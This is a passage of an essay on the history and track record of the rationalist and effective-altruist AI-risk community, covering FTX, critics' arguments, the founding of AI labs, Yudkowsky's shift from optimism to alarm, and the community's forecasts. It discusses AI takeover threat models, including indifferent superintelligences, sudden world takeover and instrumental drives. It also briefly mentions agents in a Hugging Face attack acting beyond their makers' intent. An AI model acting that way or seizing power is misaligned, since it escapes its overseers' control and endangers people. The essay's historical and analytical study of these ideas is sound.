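The similarity among members explains only some of this. Sequoia Capital, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, also lost money they had put into FTX, and these professional investors had no philosophical reason to trust Bankman-Fried. But some effective altruists had been warned. In 2018 much of the staff of Alameda Research, his trading firm, left after a dispute over how he ran it. Several of them belonged to the movement and told others in it about their concerns. Bankman-Fried used the movement's vocabulary, followed its career advice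 and paid for its projects, and a like-minded group is probably slow to believe the worst of someone like that. Still, most charities go easy on their largest donor, whether or not he shares their philosophy.

### Governments

*How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quotes the writer Casey Mock on a different omission. Mock argues that rationalists expect powerful people to pursue their interests sensibly and respond to good arguments, so they can't account for bad faith, impulse or petty rivalry. The example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Dario Amodei refused to let the military use his company's AI for mass surveillance, or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop, so Hegseth broke with him and signed a contract with OpenAI. Mock says that the community had spent years warning about machines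 that escape their makers' intentions, but apparently hadn't considered what this government would do with a technology it had been told was the hinge of history.

Members had written about races to build AI. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, all connected with the Future of Humanity Institute, circulated a mathematical model in which competing teams cut back on safety to get ahead. But the players in that model are calculating competitors, which supports Mock's more specific complaint. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's 2025 review of the literature on existential risk from AI, *AI going rogue?*, found few social and political perspectives.

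Burrell and Metcalf's experience suggests that mainstream computer science, whose researchers were not mostly rationalists, also had little room for papers about power. Social scientists, however, had been writing about power all along. The difference seems to come more from training than from temperament, though a group that recruits from mathematics and computing will have the same gap in its training.

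Marcus goes further, claiming that the warnings were free publicity for AI companies and may have made Hegseth covet the technology. He offers no evidence about what Hegseth had read or believed, and he hedges the claim with "perhaps in part". Companies selling AI also had their own reasons to tell the government that it was powerful. Marcus thinks the technology is oversold, so he needs something other than its usefulness to explain the government's interest, but someone with a higher opinion of it doesn't need another explanation. Mock's broader claim that the community's predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception" is hard to reconcile with the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents did things their makers hadn't intended.

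### People already harmed

The most common complaint is that the community worried about the end of humanity while ignoring people AI was already hurting. For example, police have arrested the wrong person after a face-recognition error, and hiring software can learn to prefer the kind of candidate a company has hired before. According to critics described by Bristow and colleagues, highly educated white men from comfortable, secular backgrounds are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone does, so extinction is the AI danger that would affect them.

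Silva and Serena Oduro tried to measure the omission in *Whose Safety?* (2026). They used a language model to assign each of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 to one main category, based on its abstract. Safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics. Of the safety papers, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

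Part of the gap comes from how the model sorted papers. It counted a paper as ethics if it dealt mainly with harms such as discrimination, and as safety if it dealt with misalignment, misuse or catastrophe, so a safety researcher who wrote a paper about racial bias would have raised the ethics total. Only 254 papers in the collection focused on race, about one in 270, and more than half of those came from three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of the collection. Machine learning researchers as a whole mostly ignored the subject, and the great majority of them had nothing to do with effective altruism.

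Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used a wider definition of safety research and got different results. The 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers they reviewed dealt largely with practical faults in current systems, and the largest group concerned noisy or unusual data. But they left out LessWrong and similar forums, where the community does much of its writing, so their review shows only that the wider field is broad, not that the community is. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as safety research, and they think it unfortunate that the term tends to be reserved for future catastrophes.

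The narrowing affects the frameworks AI companies publish to specify which model abilities should trigger extra safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and few include a trigger for discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. A company can fully follow a framework without such a trigger and still release a model that treats Black users worse than others.

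Here the community's makeup explains more than it does for FTX. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had already described the problem in "Bias in Computer Systems" in 1996, four years before the Singularity Institute opened. Members could have taken it up and mostly didn't, but they had a reason besides indifference. Most respondents in the early surveys were consequentialists, and *From paperclips to bombs* puts the share on LessWrong at 63.9%. If you add up expected deaths, extinction can outweigh everything else. Max Tegmark told an interviewer that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Someone who thinks this has considered present harms and ranked them lower, and effective altruists' heavy support for work on poverty suggests that they did care about strangers alive today.

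People outside the community can reach the same ranking. *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton about the dangers of language models that Gebru had described in the paper over which she lost her job at Google. He replied that digital intelligence replacing us was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Hinton came to his fears as an AI researcher, not as a member of the community, though he shares the education and social position that critics blame for the ranking.

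### Who founded the laboratories

Torres told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI all "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement". The profit motive easily explains ordinary companies, Torres said, but not the origins of these four, because their founders believed that AGI would be the most important event in history. The companies do have links to the community, though some are stronger than others.

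DeepMind, founded in 2010, has the earliest ties to the AI risk community. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, had won a prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch for his doctoral work on machine superintelligence. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel through the institute's annual conference, and Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, both donors to the institute, became early investors. But the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, came from charity and policy work, so saying that DeepMind came directly out of that community overstates the link.

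The community's link to OpenAI is mostly through a book and an argument. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* refers to the "doomer" canon that inspired Sam Altman to found the company. Early in 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He and Musk launched OpenAI that December, partly because Musk distrusted Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

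Anthropic has the closest ties to this community. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Tallinn led its first round of investment, and Bankman-Fried led the next with about $500 million from FTX. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. In each case, fear of AI helped produce another company building it, because the founders trusted themselves more than the people already doing it.

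Altman has said that the community contributed to this. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by getting people interested, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a man who wanted him to stop. But he was in a position to know about OpenAI, and his remark about DeepMind's funding fits with who its investors were.

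### Whether being right made matters worse

In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (July 2026), henryaj, an effective altruist since about 2013, responds to Dylan Matthews's apology for doubting the movement. He agrees that the community saw the danger of AI but argues that it would have been better if the community had seen less. He compares its members to virologists who rightly feared dangerous viruses and whose laboratory work on them plausibly caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

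His first example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent as a way of making AI do what people want. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model then learns to produce answers the second rates highly. This safety technique turned programs that merely continued a text into helpful assistants worth selling.

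The second example is scaling laws. Amodei and others at OpenAI found that language models improve smoothly and predictably as their size, data and computing power grow. A company can use this pattern to estimate what a much larger model will do before paying for it, which makes an enormous training run much less risky. henryaj, drawing on the journalist Karen Hao, describes Amodei pressing to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for one model, while many of his colleagues doubted that it would work or wanted to proceed more gradually.

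He admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, and there are reasons to think much of it would have happened anyway. Researchers at Baidu, a Chinese company with no obvious ties to the community, published evidence of predictable scaling in 2017, before OpenAI's work. Google invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind these models, the same year. As Transformer points out, a university could in principle have built the first GPT, since training a language model then took only a handful of chips. Developers can also make a fairly good assistant without the comparisons, by training a model on examples of people following instructions.

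Torres's claim that we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI without these ideologies is also too strong. The founders of AI proposed in 1955 to simulate every feature of intelligence, and ten years later Good urged the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Torres can fairly say that most researchers had retreated to narrower problems by the 2000s, and that these circles kept the older ambition going. Legg suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel, a transhumanist researcher, who used it as a book title in 2007. In *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement's great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. Since then, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have invested billions in the hope of profit, and they would have reason to continue even if every founder lost interest in the singularity.

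The ingredients of ChatGPT were mostly public by 2018, and several rich companies could have combined them. They seem to have lacked the conviction that a huge language model was worth the money, which Hao's account suggests Amodei supplied despite resistance. That makes an acceleration of one to three years more believable than one of ten. The estimate is very rough, because a single impressive result from Google or Baidu might have convinced everyone a few months later.

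People who joined the laboratories out of concern for safety usually reply that someone would have built these machines anyway, and that it is better for worried people to be in front. This holds only if being in front gives them time or influence. henryaj writes that by July 2026 a Chinese laboratory had released an open model that almost matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and cost far less. He thinks it just as likely that the push to stay ahead of China started the race. He also recalls the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard urged his colleagues to keep quiet until it seemed that Germany was building one. The early AI risk community, by contrast, had a mailing list, a forum and a book to promote, and it published nearly everything.

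## Which features of the community did the work

The extropians' public archive shows how people with much the same outlook answered the question of whether to hope for superintelligence or fear it. If the community's makeup caused the worry, most of the contrarian, numerate people who believed in thinking machines should have worried, but many were eager for them. In September 2000, *The Extropian Creed*, by the transhumanist researcher Ben Goertzel, described the group as "computer geeks and general high-tech freaks" who wanted to push every kind of technology forward as fast as possible. There is no count of how many of the list's 2,000 authors hoped for superintelligence and how many feared it, so the test relies on a few people whose messages and later writings are easy to find.

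Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the most enthusiastic. In November 1996, when he was 17, he told the list about his new web page, which gave the interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Two weeks later, in a thread about "Singularity-worship", he argued that superintelligent machines would be safe. He reasoned that people pursue most goals in order to reach some further goal, and that a much smarter mind would automatically ask for the reason behind each of its goals, until it looked for one that justified itself. He called this goal the Meaning of Life and thought it would be the same for every observer. If human lives had objective value, the machine would find that out and respect it. "So yeah, the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off," he concluded.

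If human lives had no objective value, he added, he had no ethical objection to machines grinding us up for spare atoms. He also warned against building in anything like Asimov's Laws of Robotics, because it could backfire badly. His argument has a gap, since a mind may be able to question a goal without having any reason to replace it. But he reasoned in the way the community's admirers praise, following an abstract argument without embarrassment to the strange conclusion that nobody needed to worry.

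### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In the 1990s, Yudkowsky already expected a catastrophe, but from nanotechnology rather than AI. In March 1999, in a message quoted by another member, den Otter, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. He feared a war fought with nanotechnology, which he expected before 2015 and possibly as early as 2003. He thought the most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020, and he wanted to speed it up so that it could rescue us in time. This gives some support to critics who think the community was disposed to expect an apocalypse, but it doesn't explain why he came to fear AI, the technology he had hoped would save us.

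Den Otter had already seen the problem in July 1999, when he wrote that Yudkowsky's plan was to create a superintelligence and hope it would be kind to people "instead of using our atoms for something more useful". He called this "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He preferred to wait until people could copy human minds into computers, and then copy everyone on the project at once. Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost the same words about trying to slow the singularity down. Around January 2000 Yudkowsky was still asking the list in what sense AI was not something to be excited about. He had also drafted *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed an institution to bring about the singularity, and the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000.

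In 2008 Yudkowsky told the rest of the story in a series of essays, reprinted on the website Read the Sequences. He wrote that as a boy he had thought "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality". *That Tiny Note of Discord* traces his first doubt to 2000, when he asked himself what a superintelligence should do if life turned out to have no objective meaning. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would presumably prefer not to die even then. Yudkowsky felt he owed it to Atkins to run the project Atkins believed he was funding, so he began working out how to give a machine a fallback morality.

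This fallback became "friendly AI". Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) separated how to build a transhuman mind from whether it would act benevolently. But he recalled in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that he had regarded this work as a contingency plan for an unlikely event. He still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

In 2002, Yudkowsky was writing a science fiction story about a physical effect that forces a particular outcome without any thought, according to his *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He compared it with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process. Such a process can aim at any outcome, and it won't become kinder as it gets better at reaching its target. Looking back at the AI he had designed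 in 1997, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates Yudkowsky's decision to stop to late 2002, while an index to the essays, which he edited with Ruby, gives 2003. He admits that he isn't sure of the order of events or the years, and a commenter who had known him then thought that most of the change came about a year earlier. He also wrote the essays to teach readers how to reason, which may have made his account neater than the events were. His old messages confirm his original views, but his own account is the only evidence of what changed his mind.

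If his account is right, he changed his mind because he was working full time on the problem and found a mistake in his own argument, not because of progress in AI or pressure from the group. He says his reasons for starting didn't matter and the detailed work did, which fits Karnofsky's view that the community's advantage was mostly time and attention. Part of the community's makeup also held him back. He blames six years of error on his "technophilia", the belief he had absorbed as a child that progress towards superintelligence was purely good. He first doubted it in 1997 or 1998, when other enthusiasts said foolish things about how easy nanotechnology would be to manage.

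He also describes an embarrassment specific to people who wanted to build AI, who lost status by admitting that they weren't ready to write code. So an extropian could say without losing face that machines would soon end the human era, but would find it harder to tell other AI builders that they should stop.

### Hanson and More

Hanson and More had both thought about superintelligence for years, and neither was persuaded that it would arrive suddenly. In 1998 both contributed to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection that also included pieces by the writers David Brin and Damien Broderick.

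Hanson imagined an engineer whose task is to make herself 1% smarter, again and again. If the task never gets harder, each round takes about 1% less time than the last. If the first round takes a month, infinitely many rounds take 1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 months, so her intelligence becomes infinite in under nine years. But people usually make the easy improvements first. If each round is also 1% harder than the last, every round takes a month and there is no explosion. Hanson pointed out that average IQ scores had risen during the century without speeding up, and that better computers had not helped engineers improve chips any faster, because their design tasks got harder too.

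More accepted that machines would match people but doubted that they would then quickly become much smarter, since human researchers already had human-level intelligence and hadn't managed to raise it. He also thought that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he wrote. In an August 1999 message that Yudkowsky quoted, More added that even superpowerful beings should benefit from cooperation and exchange. Den Otter found it hard to imagine why a being that could redesign itself at will would need anyone.

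Hanson and More were calm because they expected change to be gradual and power to stay spread out, which would give people time to correct mistakes. Neither relied on the machines being good. Another contributor to the 1998 collection thought that superintelligent machines might ignore us because they might not need the same resources, much as humans and bacteria can both claim to dominate the Earth. Omohundro's later argument about AI drives directly challenges this view.

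In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length whether a single project could suddenly take over the world. Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves its own tools until it can dominate most industries, and asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something comparable to the invention of animal brains or human brains. In a 2023 *Quillette* essay, Hanson argued that AIs would be our descendants, shaped by the civilisation that makes them, and that much of the fear was really about how different the future would be.

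The veterans were still divided at their online reunion in January 2026, which Mindplex reported. Natasha Vita-More said, "We've known each other for decades," and "We're not aligned." Yudkowsky now regards friendly AI as a failed project. He wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that break it. Max More replied that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AI could help to prevent this.

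We can put rough numbers on More's point. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would immediately end all these deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 600 million deaths, or 7.5% of the eight billion people alive. For someone who counts only those eight billion, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction. More and Yudkowsky could both do this calculation correctly and still disagree, because the result depends on whose lives count and how much a ten-year delay would reduce the risk.

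### Bostrom at Oxford and on the list

Nick Bostrom belonged to both academia and transhumanism. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), he studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI as an undergraduate, then physics and computational neuroscience. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and published *A History of Transhumanist Thought* in 2005 while at Oxford.

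In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom had already rejected the premise that made Yudkowsky optimistic. He wrote that a superintelligence wouldn't abandon its purpose for a worthier one just because it was intelligent, and he found nothing implausible about one devoted to turning the universe into park benches. But he wasn't alarmed, because he thought people could choose the machine's values and would give it unintended ones only by making a serious mistake. He also found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build the park-bench machine. Five years later he used paperclips as his example instead of benches, and treated building such a machine by mistake as the danger.

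Bostrom's training in philosophy may have helped him see this early. Every philosophy student meets David Hume's argument that reason alone can't tell us what to want. Yudkowsky, by contrast, left school early and taught himself. But Bostrom was also on the extropians' list and often wrote to Yudkowsky, so we can't separate the influence of his training from that of the community. He also had an academic career to lose, which makes it harder to believe that only people without reputations could raise the subject.

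Ough's history of the Future of Humanity Institute also supports the view that progress in AI drove the concern. The institute mostly studied the ethics of improving human abilities in its early years. Its staff spent more time on AI in the early 2010s, as machine learning began to advance quickly. *Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a planned book on catastrophic risks.

### Alarm from outside

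Some people outside these circles became worried faster. Bill Joy, a practical engineer who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist, met Ray Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and read an early copy of his optimistic book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Less than two years later, in April 2000, Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*, warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could destroy humanity and proposing that scientists give up some lines of research. Yudkowsky took about six years to become alarmed, and was still repeating arguments against giving up research in 2001.

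Joy didn't reach the worry independently, because a transhumanist book prompted it. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading, is a clearer example of someone who did. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he warned that machines would come to dominate people, and he then had electronics implanted in his body, partly to explore whether humans could keep up. Stuart Russell also raised the question from inside AI, as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much later. None of these people needed the community's makeup to become worried. But nobody sustained Joy's warning, because he didn't build an organisation around it and became a venture capitalist in 2005.

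### Considering the question and answering it

The community's makeup could matter a great deal even if it had no effect on people's conclusions. Suppose that 90% of extropians and 5% of computer scientists seriously considered whether superintelligence might destroy humanity, and that one in ten of those who did in each group became alarmed. Then 9% of extropians and 0.5% of computer scientists would be alarmed, an eighteenfold difference that comes entirely from how many considered the question. These figures are invented, but they fit the archive, which suggests that the extropians were distinctive in their readiness to discuss superintelligence, whatever they thought of it.

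Whether people in the community were alarmed depended mostly on whether they believed that a superintelligence might not care about people and that it would have overwhelming power. Den Otter held both beliefs and was alarmed in 1999. Yudkowsky held only the second until about 2002, and became alarmed when he adopted the first. Hanson and More rejected the second and stayed calm. These are only a handful of people, and people who accept an argument's premises usually accept its conclusion. But neither belief requires an odd temperament. The first is close to Hume's view, and the second came from Good and Vinge.

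| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Contrarian, numerate temperament | Common among people who discussed superintelligence early | Just as common among those who welcomed it |
| Belief that machine minds are possible | Bostrom, Hanson, More and Yudkowsky all held it | Turing and Good held it too, and no organised work followed |
| A free and open mailing list | Den Otter could tell Yudkowsky that his plan was suicidal | Yudkowsky rejected the objection for about three years |
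| A few founders | Yudkowsky and Bostrom started the two main institutes | Yudkowsky's institute first meant to build AI, and Bostrom's mostly studied human enhancement |
| Early patrons | Atkins and James Martin paid for the two institutes' first years | Thiel and Tallinn arrived after Yudkowsky was already alarmed |

I think the belief in machine minds and the open list did the most to get people to consider the question, and the founders and patrons did the most to keep anyone working on it. The list alone produced a lot of talk. In November 1996, after members had discussed introducing themselves to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*, Yudkowsky himself wrote to the person and complained that "actually DOING something" seemed foreign to the extropians. The complaint was unfair to some of them, but he went on to start an institute, and very few others did.

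Money explains part of the difference. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More recalled that he and another graduate student had started the Extropy Institute with no money, before Silicon Valley donors gave millions to the organisations that grew out of the movement. Bostrom was luckier. In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for a few people at the Future of Humanity Institute for three years. Martin wasn't one of the rationalists. Ough repeats a second-hand story that Bostrom won him over at a university dinner.

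Peter Thiel began matching other people's donations to the Singularity Institute in 2006, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, got involved around 2009 after reading Yudkowsky's essays. They could help to sustain the work, but they came too late to cause the original change of mind, and Tallinn's interest was partly a result of it. Patrons also didn't have to share the alarm, since Thiel later attacked Bostrom's ideas about controlling dangerous technology. Atkins is the more interesting case because he paid for a project to build superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, whom he was paying, came to think that it would kill everyone.

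Even people who agreed about the danger drew different practical conclusions. Commenting on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* in 2008, Shane Legg objected to the plan to solve safety before building anything. He thought that researchers without a concrete design would miss important problems. He also thought that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful group would probably not get there first. Yudkowsky replied that AI builders always said someone else would beat them if they delayed. In 2011 Legg, by then at DeepMind, told a LessWrong interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

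## How the community's other unusual claims turned out

The early community believed many strange things, including that AI was dangerous. Its warning about AI is better evidence of good judgement, rather than luck, if several of its other beliefs also came true.

In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, Forste wrote that extropians favoured technologies that seem a little weird to others, such as space development, cryonics, life extension, memetics (the study of ideas as things that copy themselves), AI and smart drugs. Neither a critic nor an admirer chose these examples with hindsight. AI has become enormously important. Rockets are much cheaper, but nobody has settled off Earth. Smart drugs do little for healthy people, and memetics never became an established science. But these were enthusiasms rather than dated predictions, which are easier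 to score.

### What the extropians expected by now

In 1995 seven extropians, including Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, estimated when various technologies would arrive, such as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. Tabarrok (2023) checked these estimates in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*. Drexler's were the least accurate. He expected four things by 2026, none of which has happened: complete molecular assemblers (machines that build things atom by atom), the revival of cryonics patients, uploaded human minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system.

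An effective altruist who still recommends Drexler's work replied that if it all happened in the next 30 years, Drexler would only have been wrong about the dates by a factor of two. This defence is weak, because an extra 30 years would help almost any forecaster. The critic who had raised the forecasts offered to eat a hat if more than one of them came true within those 30 years. But Drexler got something important right. In 1986 he predicted a global hypertext system within a decade, and the World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991.

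At the time, some people on the list thought the dates were too early. In Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, the interviewer, who joined in the late 1990s, recalls that he loved the group's optimism but found its timelines unrealistic. He says recent progress in AI has made him much more optimistic.

Predictions about life extension also did badly. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. At that rate, a person's remaining life expectancy would never run out. Dan Luu, an engineer who has scored the predictions of well-known futurists, points out that Kurzweil said lifespans were growing by almost half a year per year, when they were growing by about 0.2 years per year in the United States. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the predicted date to 2029.

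Cryonics is harder to judge, because its supporters didn't commit to a date. Cryonics magazine (1995) told readers that molecular repair devices should eventually allow doctors to revive stored patients. Nobody has been revived since the first person went into storage in 1967, but supporters can always say that the technology is still coming. Researchers have made some progress with preservation. In 2018 a team won a prize for preserving a pig's brain with its fine structure intact, though the chemical fixative they used would kill a living patient.

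The community's record also depends on whose beliefs we count. Most LessWrong readers in 2012 doubted that cryonics would work, so the typical member won't have been wrong if it never does. The boldest claims and the AI warning both came from a few prominent people.

### Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky has the longest public record in the community. In 2022 he was writing that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and many effective altruists were frightened. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that they shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's estimate more than those of other people who had thought hard about the question. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) listed six examples that count against Yudkowsky's record, but said that he had cherry-picked them and that a complete review would look better for Yudkowsky.

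Nanotechnology is the clearest failed prediction. In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky feared a nanotechnology war, but neither the war nor the technology arrived. His fear resembled his later fear of AI, since he expected a new technology to arrive suddenly and destroy humanity by default. In an essay he last updated in 1999, he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", three years earlier than the date he attributed to Drexler. He wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse".

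In 2001 the institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It also sponsored a new programming language, Flare, whose documentation promised solutions to problems that no other language could realistically solve. Garfinkel found little sign that later AI developers had used any of this work. One of his critics pointed out that the institute had called its dates "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. This is fair, but the dates the institute thought most likely were still wrong, and so was the idea that a tiny group would build such an AI.

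Yudkowsky still held that idea in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. He described a typical scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team adds a few deep insights to what other scientists have published and writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Hanson asked whether the economy might then grow a hundred billion billion times larger in a week. Yudkowsky said this sounded wrong except at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology, and that several years of development would come first.

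Yudkowsky's reasons were mostly about how simple intelligence might be. The human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, so the instructions for a brain can't be very long. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no science, so a small change in design can apparently make a huge difference. Garfinkel accepts that a fairly short program might be enough for human-level intelligence. But a short program can still need enormous computing power to learn, and developers improved AI largely by training bigger networks on more data, which fits Hanson's emphasis on computing power and content. Hanson didn't foresee deep learning either, and he praised Cyc, a project to type common-sense facts into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end.

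The community's neglect of neural networks also counts against it, because Yudkowsky was right about the danger of AI but wrong about which technology would bring it. In November 2008 he wrote that a network's resemblance to the brain was no good reason to expect it to be intelligent. Four years later the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, and neural networks have driven nearly all the progress that made people take AI seriously. Yudkowsky has credited Demis Hassabis with the bold prediction that deep learning would work at all, and in 2023 Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would get.

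The remaining cases are matters of opinion. Garfinkel thinks that by the early 2010s Yudkowsky's arguments had serious gaps, partly because they relied on a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, yet Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of catastrophe at around 50%. Garfinkel also criticises his use of "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some quantity. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money through a series of trades that each look good to it, so one might expect a capable machine to become a single-minded maximiser. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that we can describe any behaviour as maximising something, so the theorem doesn't show that a machine will pursue dangerous goals.

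Garfinkel's last complaint was that Yudkowsky hadn't shown publicly that he had learned from these mistakes. Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2002, and he told readers on his website to treat it as if a different person with the same name had written it. In 2021 he had written about the mistakes, describing himself as "a certain teenaged futurist" and saying that almost nobody put probabilities on forecasts in 1999. A reader replied that Hanson had been writing about betting on scientific claims since 1990. Garfinkel said he had looked for a post in which Yudkowsky explained what the nanotechnology mistake had taught him about forecasting AI, but hadn't found one.

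### What Garfinkel took back

Garfinkel later corrected several parts of his post. He said he had not really defended his main conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky, and should have either argued for it or dropped it. He admitted that he had used the examples that came to mind after reading many old papers and mailing-list messages, and that he should have said so. He said he would have narrowed his point about a sudden jump to the claim that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good enough arguments to be very confident of one. He would also have added caveats to the case about coherence arguments, or left it out, because Shah and another commenter had shown him a more charitable reading of what Yudkowsky meant.

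Garfinkel still thought that Yudkowsky tends towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. One critic had compared citing the nanotechnology case to digging up someone's silly high-school essay. Garfinkel disagreed, because very few young people decide that a technology is about to kill everyone, found an organisation to prevent it and spend years working on it. He is right that this makes the case more relevant. But it's a single case from when Yudkowsky was about 20, and critics can only use it because Yudkowsky published what he thought.

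The corrections mostly weaken the disputed cases and don't affect the two failed predictions that had dates. The post is therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky's dates were unreliable and his confidence too high. We can't infer much from it about how often he was right, because Garfinkel wasn't trying to count his successes.

### COVID-19

Rationalists often cite the pandemic as their other great success, and dated posts support some of this. On 27 January 2020, when China had confirmed only a few thousand cases, the effective altruist Matthew Barnett posted a warning about the outbreak on the EA Forum. Four days later Vox asked on Twitter whether it would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No". In mid-February the technology site Recode was still treating investors who refused to shake hands as a curiosity. At the end of the month the rationalist blogger Jacob Falkovich published "Seeing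 the Smoke", which urged readers to prepare and argued that most people were waiting for somebody else to look worried. Italy locked down on 9 March, and the United States declared a national emergency on 13 March.

The specialists were just as early, though. On 28 January, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* calling for urgent preparations, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency two days later. In mid-February the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said that the virus might infect 40% to 70% of the world's adults. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control told Americans to expect it to spread in their communities and to prepare for severe disruption. Falkovich's essay came out about two days later.

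The rationalists were perhaps two or three weeks ahead of most newspapers and politicians, and about level with epidemiologists. They did well to believe the epidemiologists before most people did, which takes some indifference to looking foolish. But they were repeating a warning that experts had already given, whereas with AI most experts disagreed with them. They had also been thinking about pandemics for years, and in the 2012 LessWrong census readers rated an engineered pandemic the most likely disaster.

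Careful forecasters could easily miss the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2020 Scott Alexander recalled that on 20 February the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters had put only a 3% chance on more than 200,000 confirmed cases a month later, and the count did pass 200,000 by then. Alexander thought the press's bigger failure was its handling of uncertainty. In his view, a 10% chance of a terrible pandemic was reason enough to prepare, but journalists had treated the lack of proof as a reason to relax. The community had worried about AI because of the same reasoning about uncertain risks, which worked in the case of Covid-19.

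### Forecasts for 2025

Dylan Matthews changed his mind in 2026 partly because of forecasting records. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, both from effective altruist circles, made forecasts about AI in 2025 that Matthews found very accurate. Their main mistake was to expect AI companies to earn much less than they did. Cotra also came third out of 413 people in a public survey of forecasts for that year. The survey is more informative than a list of memorable successes because everyone answered the same questions in advance, so we can compare her with the others.

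But a person can forecast next year's test scores and revenue well by following existing trends closely, which is a different skill from judging whether AI will destroy humanity. Cotra's longer forecasts also changed a lot. In 2020 she estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050, but two years later she decided that was too late and moved the date to around 2040. Yudkowsky's institute had erred in the opposite direction, with forecasts that were much too early. Cotra's success also came after the community had stopped being small and odd, so it is better evidence about the movement that grew out of it than about the original members.

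### How other futurists have done

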